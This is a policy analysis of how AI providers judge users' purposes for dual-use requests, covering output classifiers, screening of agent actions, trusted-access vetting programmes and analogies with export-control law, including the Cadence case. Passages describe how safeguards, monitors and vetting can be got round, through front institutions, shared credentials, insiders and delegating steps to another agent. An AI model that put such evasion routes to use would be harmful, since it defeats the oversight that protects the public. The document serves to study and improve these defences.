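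A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whether the person who receives it claimed to be a chemist or a novelist. A control that judges only the model's output can ignore such claims, which a dishonest user can easily change, so a thief gains nothing by posing as a security tester. An exchange classifier may offer slightly less of this protection because it reads the user's story along with the answer.

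But the maintainer, the tester and the thief all need the same list of flaws, so a rule about the list must help all of them or none. The fireworks example has the same problem, because GPT-5 also withholds the figures from a licensed professional preparing a legal display, who has to look them up in the data sheet.

Partial answers solve this in some cases, and the earlier comparison of benefit and harm helps to identify them. Let *d* be the level of detail, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full answer. Let *B*(*d*) be the benefit to each honest asker at that level, *H*(*d*) the harm that each malicious one would do, and *p* the share who are malicious. The provider should choose the *d* that makes

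(1 − *p*) × *B*(*d*) − *p* × *H*(*d*)

as large as possible. Suppose that a general overview of car theft gives a worried owner 80% of the benefit of a detailed manual, but allows only 5% of the harm. The overview keeps most of what honest people want and removes nearly all of the danger.

Now suppose that benefit and harm both grow in proportion to detail, so that half an answer gives half of each. Writing *B* and *H* for their values at full detail, the expression becomes

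*d* × [(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*].

The provider's best choice is the full answer if the bracket is positive and a refusal if it is negative, so the choice is again all or nothing. A partial answer may be even worse when the answer is a list of flaws, because the maintainer has to fix every flaw while the thief may need only one. Half the list could give the maintainer half the benefit and the thief nearly all of what he wants.

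Safe-completion therefore works best where the danger lies in operational details that most honest people don't need. That is probably the case for questions asked out of general curiosity about crime and weapons, but it is much less true of professional security work or drug development, where people ask because they need those details.

Output checks also depend on recognising a dangerous answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot pick out harmful prompts, and that in some settings no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones. The proofs use deliberately contrived models, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show how well filters work on today's assistants.

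### When the output is an action

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. If the thief only gets a list of flaws from a chatbot, the break-in happens later, out of the provider's sight. But if the thief uses an agent, the break-in itself may pass through the provider's systems as commands aimed at a particular company's server. Screening those commands can reveal the target and the attempt to get in, neither of which appears in a list of flaws.

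A provider that wants to prevent an agent from doing damage has to judge each action before the agent takes it. Half a dangerous text may be useless to the reader, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may already have deleted a database. Judging an action beforehand can be difficult because its consequences may not be obvious from the command. Ball and colleagues argue that in some situations the only way to judge how harmful an action is would be to carry it out.

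A sandbox, a closed environment that contains an agent's actions, makes such a trial safer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes sandboxing for models in research, along with blocking safeguards and monitoring. But customers mostly want agents to work on their real systems, and a sandbox would prevent that.

The consequences of an agent's actions also don't depend on the user's story. Under the passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the user describes the task as a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions to do otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that direct effects should count as real too. He also reports a new rule that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. A check on one agent's commands would achieve little if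 that agent could pass the forbidden step to another.

Most commands in a long task are routine, so judging them one at a time can miss what they do together. Stateful monitoring is meant to address this by considering the commands as a group, but even a complete record of them can't show whether the server's owner has authorised the work. To establish that, the provider needs information about the user.

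## How do user-level controls judge purpose?

A company may hire someone to attack its own server, and a drug developer may need to know exactly how a toxin works. Providers handle such cases through trusted access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early version, in which Anthropic could exempt organisations it already dealt with from some of its classifiers. Anthropic kept monitoring these organisations and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had separate programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

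### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Suppose a security tester and a thief both ask for a working exploit for the same flaw, which the model could write for either of them. If Anthropic has approved the tester, he gets the exploit from Mythos. The thief has access only to Fable, so he gets whatever a weaker model will give him. Since the request and the underlying model are the same, the difference in help depends only on whether Anthropic approved the user in advance.

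The pairing also gives a rough measure of how much performance a user gains from standing. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The previous pair differed more on a coding test, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. So most users lose little without standing, but a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with their owners' permission, loses most of what the newer model adds, because Fable 5.1 routes requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to Anthropic's Opus models.

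Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. A tester vetted for cybersecurity who asks about a toxin faces the same biology safeguards as any other user.

Vetting helps only if it turns away malicious applicants more often than honest ones. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are malicious, *a* the share of honest applicants whom the provider approves, and *m* the share of malicious ones whom it approves. Among approved users, the odds of malice are

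*p* / (1 − *p*) × *m* / *a*.

Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is a thief, and that the provider approves half of the honest applicants but only 2% of the thieves. The odds that an approved user is a thief fall 25-fold, to about one in 25,000. By the earlier comparison of benefit and harm, answering approved users is the better policy unless the harm a thief would do is more than about 25,000 times the benefit to an honest user. Without vetting, the limit was 999 times. But the provider turns away half of the honest applicants, and it can't observe *m*, because the impostors it approves look like everyone else.

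### What the programmes check

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. *Be om Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Norwegian edition of OpenAI's application form, gives the terms for organisations. OpenAI describes two of its biology programmes in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the latter covering a family of specialised models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access for offensive testing, and Specialized Access for testing critical infrastructure such as power grids.

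| Programme | Verified | Only declared | Unlocked | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Government ID; a hardware key for individuals; business details for organisations | That the work is defensive and authorised | Fewer refusals; specialised cyber models in the higher tier | Requests that look offensive, abusive or too ambiguous |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Research purpose; internal controls | OpenAI's mainline models for biology | OpenAI's most capable biology models |
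| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | The organisation | Research and intended use | Specialised biology models, in two tiers | Products for outside customers; the strongest models, for the lower tier |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Government ID or business registration; evidence of testing work for Red Team Access | Planned work; security controls; permission for each test | Malware analysis at the lowest tier, exploit development above it | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, any request with a stated malicious aim |

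Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Mythos for professional research and development, while its safeguards in other fields stay on. Anthropic built the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August 2026. The company said little in its announcement about what applicants must prove.

Identity checks for individuals are strict but narrow. OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-checking company, to examine a government ID, and it also considers signals such as the health of the user's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes this check from the hardware key, a small physical device that the user needs to log in. The ID check ties a real person to the account, and the key makes it hard for anyone else to use it. Neither shows what the user intends to do. Anthropic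 also uses Persona and rejects student cards and employee badges as proof of identity. The check therefore establishes a legal name but not a profession, so it can't verify an independent researcher's description of her work. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days.

Anthropic requires much more evidence before it unlocks exploit development. An established testing firm must show, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show at least a year of registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This kind of evidence is a record of conduct outside Anthropic's systems, and it is much harder to invent than a stated intention.

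Unlike a criminal, though, a legitimate tester has the owner's permission to attack a particular server, and Anthropic largely relies on the applicant's word for that. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic vets the team but not each target, so a criminal who works for an accredited firm could ask for an exploit against a company that never hired it. Anthropic does require a firm to get separate permission to work for clients, who usually receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and never prompt the model themselves.

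OpenAI has stricter approval requirements for stronger models. Under Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, approved users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Users need Daybreak Red to have those safeguards relaxed, and a further, separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also connect from approved internet addresses. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

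### A close reading of the biology terms

OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research combine verified identity, declared use and conduct. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to their organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf.

OpenAI requires applicants to declare a research purpose that is "consistent with the applicant’s institutional mission". This tests whether the purpose is plausible for the institution, so it would presumably exclude a haulage company that declared an interest in toxins, but not someone in a toxicology department who intended to poison people. The approved uses are very broad, from vaccine development and laboratory support to supervised teaching and regulatory paperwork. The stricter limit is that each organisation may do only what it described in its approved application. It must report any material change, and OpenAI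 treats false information as a material breach of the contract.

The conduct clauses make the customer responsible for much of the monitoring. The customer declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct and basic insider-risk controls, such as regular reviews of who has access. It must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can, at its sole discretion, demand more documents or suspend access without a refund.

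Suppose that an influenza institute gets approval, and that one of its researchers later starts asking about toxins. Her identity and employer are the same as before, but her work no longer matches the application, which is a breach even if the research is innocent. The institute's named lead is the person best placed to notice and to find out why. If the lead reports misuse, the whole institute may lose access. If the lead misses it and an injured third party wins damages from OpenAI, the institute has to pay them under the indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. (OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise.)

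The indemnity gives the institute a financial reason to watch its staff, but the threat of suspension gives it a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. The 24-hour rule therefore works best when the institute believes that OpenAI would find out anyway, which depends on OpenAI's own monitoring.

OpenAI applies a more demanding test to its most capable biology models. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires legitimate research with "clear public benefit", along with good governance and secure access. Public benefit is a stricter requirement than harmlessness, since plenty of commercial research is harmless but mainly benefits the company doing it.

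Rosalind's two tiers also show how a provider can monitor users less if it vets them more. Discovery, the lower tier, is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research, the higher tier, provides stronger models for frontier biology, and OpenAI monitors it less strictly. Less monitoring probably suits a drug company with secrets to protect, but it means OpenAI has less oversight of the people who get the most capable help.

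### Vetting scientists as banks vet customers

*Know Your Scientist* proposes moving most of the vetting from the AI company to the researcher's employer. Feldman and colleagues model the proposal on anti-money-laundering rules, under which an alert about a transaction leads to an investigation, and the transaction can still go ahead if the explanation is credible.

In the proposal's first tier, researchers apply through an institution that vouches for them and shares the consequences if they misuse the tool. The company that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust, more strictly for riskier tools, and rejects anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological-weapons laws. In the second tier, software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and estimates its function. The host can freeze a worrying result until a person has checked it against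 the declared use. The third tier adds up warning signs over time, and a person decides on any suspension. Hosts would also share lists of banned users so that those users could not simply move to a competitor.

Feldman and colleagues justify this by claiming that checks on content are "fundamentally ill-suited to biology". Software that looks for resemblance to known pathogens will miss a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them, and nobody can reliably predict from a new sequence whether it would cause disease. Harmless work can also look dangerous. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen that the vaccine is supposed to stop.

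The claim applies better to tools that design proteins than to assistants that answer questions in words. Anthropic's August revision of its biology classifier let through many more medical and elementary questions while still catching dual-use research. Content fails as a guide to the user's purpose mainly among professionals, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask for the same thing.

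The proposal also needs content checks to work. If a researcher declares a study of mitochondrial genomes but produces something viral, the host can detect the mismatch only by checking the output. If a vetted researcher designs a toxin unlike any known one, the software in the second tier raises no flag. The third tier then has very little to combine, and unusual patterns of access may be the only clue. The scheme is therefore weak against the same novel designs that Feldman and colleagues use to criticise content checks.

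Recent cases support their view that information about the user can help. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse that included five cases of dual-use biological research, and Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that the company banned accounts. The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic found one project worrying partly because it could tell the work was meant for a military research institute. Anthropic still didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. A military institute would also vouch for its own staff, so in such a case the proposal would depend on the host refusing to trust the institute.

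Vetting is weakest against sophisticated users, who now worry Anthropic most. In the passages of the report that WDBO quotes, Anthropic says its 2025 safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and that it can no longer be sure its models wouldn't help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. A novice with no institution would fail at the first tier of vetting, but a sophisticated team may have a laboratory, a payroll and a biosafety committee. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, and expect their scheme mainly to deter people acting alone.

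### Who is shut out?

Requirements that keep out impostors also exclude honest people who have no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic accepts independent researchers and open-source maintainers for Defense Access but reserves exploit development for organisations. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a customer who used Claude for defensive work asked how to join and learned that enterprise teams could apply through Cursor but people on individual plans could not.

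Access can also depend on the user's location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only laboratories at US universities. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations.

Feldman and colleagues reply that an institution could sponsor an outsider. They add that most biological designs are useless without a laboratory, so anyone with a serious use for them needs an institution anyway, and that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. This is persuasive for the riskiest biology but much less so for cybersecurity, where the maintainer of a widely used program may work alone and need only a laptop to protect thousands of companies.

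Sponsoring a guest also puts the sponsor's own access at risk for little benefit. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, so a stranger whom nobody had time to vet would look suspicious. Laboratories in poorer countries could have a similar problem. The proposal's suggested signs of trustworthiness include a biosafety committee, federally funded research and an existing relationship with the host, and a careful laboratory in Kampala might have none of these.

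Providers can fairly answer that people without approval still have access to the general models. Anthropic gives the example of the Violet Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare genetic diseases and uses Claude to analyse experimental data and draft regulatory filings. Access to GPT-Rosalind has also widened, from only US enterprise customers in April 2026 to eligible organisations worldwide by September.

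But a weaker model is a poor substitute in the fields where researchers most need the stronger one. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places in August, it kept those in biology and chemistry on its weaker Opus models. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. That programme is also limited to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

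### Theft, insiders and private licences

Someone who can't get approval might steal an approved account, but providers have fairly good defences against this. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. A hardware key stops most remote thieves, but it can't stop a member from lending it to a friend. OpenAI's terms forbid organisations from sharing credentials, but OpenAI can enforce this only if it learns of the sharing.

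Approved users can also have bad intentions from the start or develop them later. Suppose each has a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing the access in a given year. If 1,000 organisations each had 75 approved users, the limit for Red Team Access, the expected number of cases would be 7.5 a year. With 25 users each, the limit for Specialized Access, it would be 2.5. Limiting the number of users is crude, but it reduces expected misuse without requiring anyone to predict who will misuse the access.

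Anthropic adds background checks in those two tiers, and it keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers store the data themselves. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects confidential work, and an honest company can still catch a rogue employee. Human review is less reliable if the company itself is misusing the model, because the reviewer works for the company. Feldman and colleagues accept that no access control fully solves the insider problem.

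The last objection is that AI companies are becoming licensing bodies. OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't overrule a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and can look up someone's identity records to review an appeal. But a mistaken refusal could be costly for a freelance tester whose competitors have access.

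In the companies' defence, they are free to choose their customers, and they can change a rule or close an account far faster than a public agency could. Feldman and colleagues prefer to start with voluntary vetting because it needs no new law. They would consider federal vetting for the riskiest models but think it would be the hardest option to carry out. The government already has a role, since Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials. Applicants may therefore face a decision made partly by the state, without the reasons and right of appeal they could expect when applying for a public licence.

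One modest improvement would be for the companies to publish how many people apply, what share they approve and how many later lose access. Neither appears to have done so. Anthropic has said that it extended Project Glasswing, an earlier access programme, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and that high demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access past their two-week target. These details give some idea of scale and demand, but not of how many honest applicants the companies turn away. The companies could estimate that number by re-examining a sample of their refusals.

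## How do export controls decide what an item is for?

Governments were licensing dual-use goods long before AI companies began vetting users. A lathe can cut parts for cars or missiles, and an official can't observe a foreign buyer's purpose any better than an AI provider can observe a user's. Export law therefore makes the seller partly responsible for judging the buyer's purpose and describes the signs a seller should notice.

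The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules for dual-use goods. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it (the end use), and what else they do. The seller can look up the first and usually learns the second from the order. The other three concern the end use and the end user, who finally uses the item.

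### Controlling the item or the buyer

List-based control starts from the item. The Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology by their technical properties, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each kind. If the chart has an X in the relevant box, the seller needs a licence even when the buyer is reputable, unless an exception applies.

Most goods aren't on the control list. BIS puts them in a "basket" category called EAR99, and they usually don't need an export licence. Brian Nilsson (2000), then a Commerce Department official, put them at over 95% of US exports in his speech *“Catch All” Controls*. A catch-all control covers these unlisted items when the exporter knows of a prohibited end use or the government tells them of one. An unlisted lathe can go to a car factory without a licence but need one to go to a missile factory.

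Nilsson traces the idea to the early 1980s, when the United States began to control ordinary goods intended for nuclear weapons work. As the Cold War ended, the United States relaxed its control lists, and the number of licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. But before and during the Gulf War, US officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

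The White House announced a wider catch-all, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, on December 13, 1990. Fitzwater (1990) explained in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* that exporters would need a licence for goods that might contribute to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, as they already did for nuclear weapons. The package also extended the control lists by putting worldwide controls on 50 chemicals. The White House planned to have it in force by February 16, 1991.

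Controls on end users can cover a wide range of goods. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* describes a provision covering any goods for a publicly listed company or ministry engaged in worrying activities. It notes that this could affect firms such as MBB, a large German defence company that had helped Iraq make missiles. A company of that size buys many things for innocent reasons, and a control on the company affects all of them.

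### What counts as knowing

Part 744 of the regulations contains most of the catch-all rules. One section covers nuclear explosives and some other nuclear work, another missiles and drones, and a third chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world. Later sections cover military users in particular countries, supercomputers and advanced chips. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, the rule on chemical and biological weapons applies "when you know" that the item is for such a weapon, so its scope depends on what counts as knowing.

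The knowledge standard is the legal test of what an exporter knew or had reason to know. BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance to include certainty, but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning more. A seller who suspects that a customer works for a missile factory, and therefore leaves the customer's explanatory email unopened, may count as knowing it.

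Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, dates this test in the export rules to 1996. US anti-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988 to cover companies that pay bribes through an agent. BIS (2004) proposed changing the definition, but the old wording is still in force.

Sometimes a seller must apply for a licence because it lacks information. Under the missile section of BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), a seller needs a licence if it knows that an item is for rockets or drones in certain countries but can't find out how far they can fly, even though knowing the range might have shown whether a licence was otherwise required.

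BIS explains how to apply the knowledge standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists 29 red flags. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance, a customer who wants a product without knowing what it can do, and a freight company listed as the final destination.

If there are no red flags, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should either drop the sale or send BIS the details and wait.

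These rules alone would reward a firm for learning as little as possible, so BIS warns firms against self-blinding, or cutting off information that would normally reach them. A manager may not, for example, tell sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for. Such a policy gives the firm no protection and usually counts against it when BIS sets a penalty. The law can also treat one employee's knowledge as the firm's, so a firm needs a way to get a salesperson's doubts to someone with the authority to stop the sale.

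Early on, exporters complained that they didn't know which buyers worried the government. Nilsson says that officials created the "is informed" process in response. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, or for certain items going to a certain customer, because the risk of diversion to a prohibited use is unacceptable. An official may give this notice orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. BIS also requires the exporter to stop goods already on their way. Once notified, the seller needs the licence whatever it thinks of the customer. The short-lived export order that Anthropic received in June 2026 also came as a letter.

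BIS can warn all exporters at once by publishing a name. Its Entity List identifies people and organisations to which exports need special licences, along with some addresses through which sensitive goods often pass. According to BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, its Unverified List contains parties that officials checked but could not confirm were acting in good faith when they carried out end-use checks. A seller can still send them goods that need no licence, but must get a signed statement first. A seller who knows about a prohibited use has no excuse, even if the buyer is not listed and no letter has arrived.

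### One sale, from order to shipment

Suppose a US company makes a metal-cutting lathe that isn't on the control list. A carpet importer in a country under no embargo orders one for $200,000 and declines the installation that comes with it. Neither the importer nor its address appears on any government list.

The order raises two red flags, because a carpet importer has no obvious use for a lathe and most buyers want an expensive machine properly installed. The seller must therefore inquire. BIS doesn't prescribe questions, but the seller would sensibly ask what the lathe will make, where it will be located, who will install and run it, and whether the importer is buying it for someone else.

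Some invented numbers show why the law calls for questions at this point instead of a refusal. Let one order in 10,000 for such lathes come from a weapons programme. Assume that the mismatch with the buyer's business is 100 times as common in those orders as in honest ones, that declining installation is ten times as common, and that the two signs are independent. The odds that this order is for weapons are then about

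1/10,000 × 100 × 10 = 1/10.

The importer is still very probably honest. If it then refuses to say where the lathe is going, and such evasion is 20 times as common among weapons buyers as among honest ones, the odds that the order is for weapons rise to two to one. Most people would call that a high probability, although the regulations set no figure.

But the importer may explain that it has just bought a loom-repair workshop whose engineers already run two similar lathes and install their own machines. The seller finds the purchase in a company register and telephones the workshop. If evidence this good is 20 times as common among honest buyers as among dishonest ones, the odds fall to one in 200. Both red flags now have an explanation, and the seller may ship without a licence.

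If the importer stays evasive, the seller should cancel the order or apply to BIS. A seller that ships anyway hasn't automatically broken the law, since the lathe may really be for looms. But if it was for missiles, officials can use the unanswered questions as evidence that the seller knew.

Officials who review an application ask many of the same questions but have better information. For nuclear cases, the listed factors include whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. Officials also consider past diversions, the buyer's assurances and intelligence about the country. According to Nilsson, BIS refers applications to other departments, most often Defense, Energy and State.

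### Europe's rules and technical assistance

In the EU, Article 3 of Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence (an "authorisation") to export listed items. Article 4, the catch-all, covers unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can carry them, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. The exporter's duties under Article 4 depend on how much it knows about the intended use.

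| What the exporter has | United States | EU-wide rule | EU countries with a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice from the government | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Certainty about a prohibited use | Needs a licence | Must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Grounds for suspicion that inquiry hasn't removed | Should drop the sale or go to BIS; shipping risks a violation | No duty under Article 4 | Needs a licence |

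Each member state can choose whether to adopt the stricter test. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists 16 of the 27 as adopters, although Belgium has it only in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France and the Netherlands have not adopted it. If the carpet importer's evasions gave real grounds to suspect a missile programme, a Swedish manufacturer would need a licence to sell it the lathe, but a German one would need a licence only if it was aware of the missile use or had heard from the authorities.

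Article 8 is the closest legal parallel to a rule on AI advice, because it controls help as well as goods. It covers technical assistance, which includes "instruction, advice, training, transmission of working knowledge or skills", whether in person, by telephone or by electronic means. A provider who is aware that help with a listed item is for one of the Article 4 uses must tell the authorities, who decide whether the help needs a licence. If the authorities have already warned the provider of such a use, the help needs a licence.

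If an engineer in Milan knows that a customer abroad makes missiles, she has to notify the authorities before explaining to the customer over a video call how to calibrate a listed machine, much as she would before exporting an unlisted machine for the same purpose. An AI model could give the same advice. The definition of a provider includes companies, so an EU company that offered the model could plausibly fall under Article 8. It is much less clear whether the company would be "aware" of a purpose that a user typed into a chat no employee had read.

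Article 8 also covers only help related to listed items, unless a member state extends it, and only help that goes abroad or to a foreign resident visiting the EU. It exempts public information and basic scientific research. A laboratory can still fall under it by hosting a visitor. *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance*, by the University of Liège research unit ESU ULiège, describes a non-EU researcher who joins an EU laboratory and gets technical help with listed items. If the laboratory is aware of a weapons use, or the authorities have told it of one, it must notify them or get a licence.

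The United States controls such help by regulating the person who gives it. Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a US person needs a licence to perform any service they know may assist a chemical or biological weapons programme in any country. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) notes that this applies even if the help involves no item subject to the regulations.

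Article 8 exempts the transfer of information in the public domain, but the US rule on supporting weapons programmes has no such exemption. A US consultant who knowingly guided a weapons team through published papers could therefore break the law without revealing anything secret. The US approach fits AI assistance better, because a model can help a poisoner by finding, selecting and explaining facts that are already public.

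### How Cadence sold to a university under another name

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells hardware and software for designing computer chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used US parts in supercomputers that officials believed served nuclear weapons work.

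According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing on the day it took effect. But Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under another name, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans to CSCC between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million. The products were lightly controlled or not on the control list at all, but they needed a licence because of who was buying them.

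BIS didn't add the name CSCC to the Entity List until 2022, so a name search would have found nothing, but there were plenty of other warning signs. Cadence recorded the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, which doesn't exist, while 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. In training invitations for CSCC staff, the subsidiary wrote that the university would pay their expenses. Engineers supervised an installation at the campus, and one technician described the site as a "military based campus". In 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese.

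Some employees knew who the real customer was. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Staff in China also concealed the customer's identity from compliance staff. They earned commissions on their sales, which gave them a personal reason to keep the account open. Senior managers elsewhere missed or ignored the signs. In August 2016 a vice president wrote that CSCC worked on China's TianHe supercomputers, the machines that had led to the university's listing. The subsidiary went on to make over $43 million in further sales to CSCC.

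In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that the sales involved no prohibited end use or end user. Sales continued for another 20 months. A customer that already trades under a false name will presumably sign a false assurance, so asking for one could not resolve the doubts raised by Cadence's own records.

The sales stopped in September 2020, after a change in the rules on military users led Cadence's US lawyers to check more carefully. But Cadence then began moving CSCC's contracts, software and designs to Phytium, a chip company that one employee called "the same customer". Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, about a week before BIS listed it too. The current guidance includes red flags for similar situations, such as a new customer that shares managers with a listed company or requests a product made for that company.

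After each agency credited payments to the other, the criminal and civil penalties came to more than $140 million, about three times the $45.3 million in sales. Even if the sales had been all profit, a company expecting that penalty would have lost money on average if its chance of being caught was above about one in three. If half had been profit, the threshold would be about one in six. Nobody knows the true chance, because only detected cases can be counted.

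The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for Reason to Know* treats the Cadence case as an answer to members of Congress, who had complained in late 2024 that BIS wasn't using its full definition of knowledge. BIS said it wanted penalties strong enough to deter others. The case is good evidence that the government can punish a firm for ignoring warning signs, but it is less encouraging about prevention, since the university kept getting Cadence's products for more than five years after the university was listed.

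### Signs that an AI provider could use

The government could hold Cadence responsible by pointing to what its employees had seen, written and failed to pass on, without establishing what the university planned to do with each chip design tool. Export law lists warning signs that an attentive seller can notice. Sellers don't have to know a buyer's private intentions, but they must ask about any sign that appears and are penalised for ignoring it.

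An AI provider could look for similar signs. An account in the name of a dental practice that asks for working exploits resembles the bakery ordering lasers. The provider could ask who owns the target system and what the work is for, and check the answers before deciding. OpenAI requires a biology applicant's purpose to fit the institution's mission, which is similar to what licensing officials ask about an end user.

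An exporter can easily justify an afternoon of telephone calls to check a $200,000 sale, but a single AI request may be worth only a few cents. Even an accurate screen flags mostly honest requests, and a person would have to follow up each flag. Inquiry therefore suits patterns in an account and applications for powerful tools better than individual requests. BIS has applied inquiry to computing at roughly that level. Under one of its red flags, a company that rents out computing power to a foreign customer for training certain advanced AI models should ask whether the customer intends to export the model.

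The rule against self-blinding is also useful, but a crude version would conflict with privacy. BIS tells firms not to cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business, but it does not tell them to collect everything they could. By analogy, an AI company could reasonably promise a hospital not to keep its conversations. The company would have a much weaker defence if it switched off an existing monitor because it kept finding abuse. It also should not be able to plead ignorance if its support staff learned that a supposed security tester had no client but never told the team that approves access.

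### What a seller can't see

BIS publishes its red flags, so buyers can read them too. A careful weapons programme would set up a front company that actually machines metal, accept installation, pay in the usual way and move the lathe later. Its papers might be false in every important respect, but the seller would be entitled to believe them if nothing looked wrong. The law accepts such missed cases because the alternative is to make every exporter investigate every customer. CSCC was an easier case because its false name concealed little from the employees who dealt with it.

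Resale is a different problem, because an honest buyer may sell the item on to a dishonest one. Red flags help a little. If a distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment that suppliers normally customise for the end user, the seller has to find out who the end user is. Later maintenance requests may also show that somebody has altered a machine for a more advanced use. Governments can also attach conditions to a licence. When President George H. W. Bush approved several exports of high-performance computers in 1990, he required strict safeguards to keep them in peaceful civilian use. But an unlisted lathe is usually exported without a licence, so there are no conditions to enforce.

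An AI provider has one advantage over the lathe-maker, because a user who wants more help has to come back for it. The provider can watch how the work develops and close the account. But it can't take back an answer, and a user can pass on an answer more easily than a lathe.

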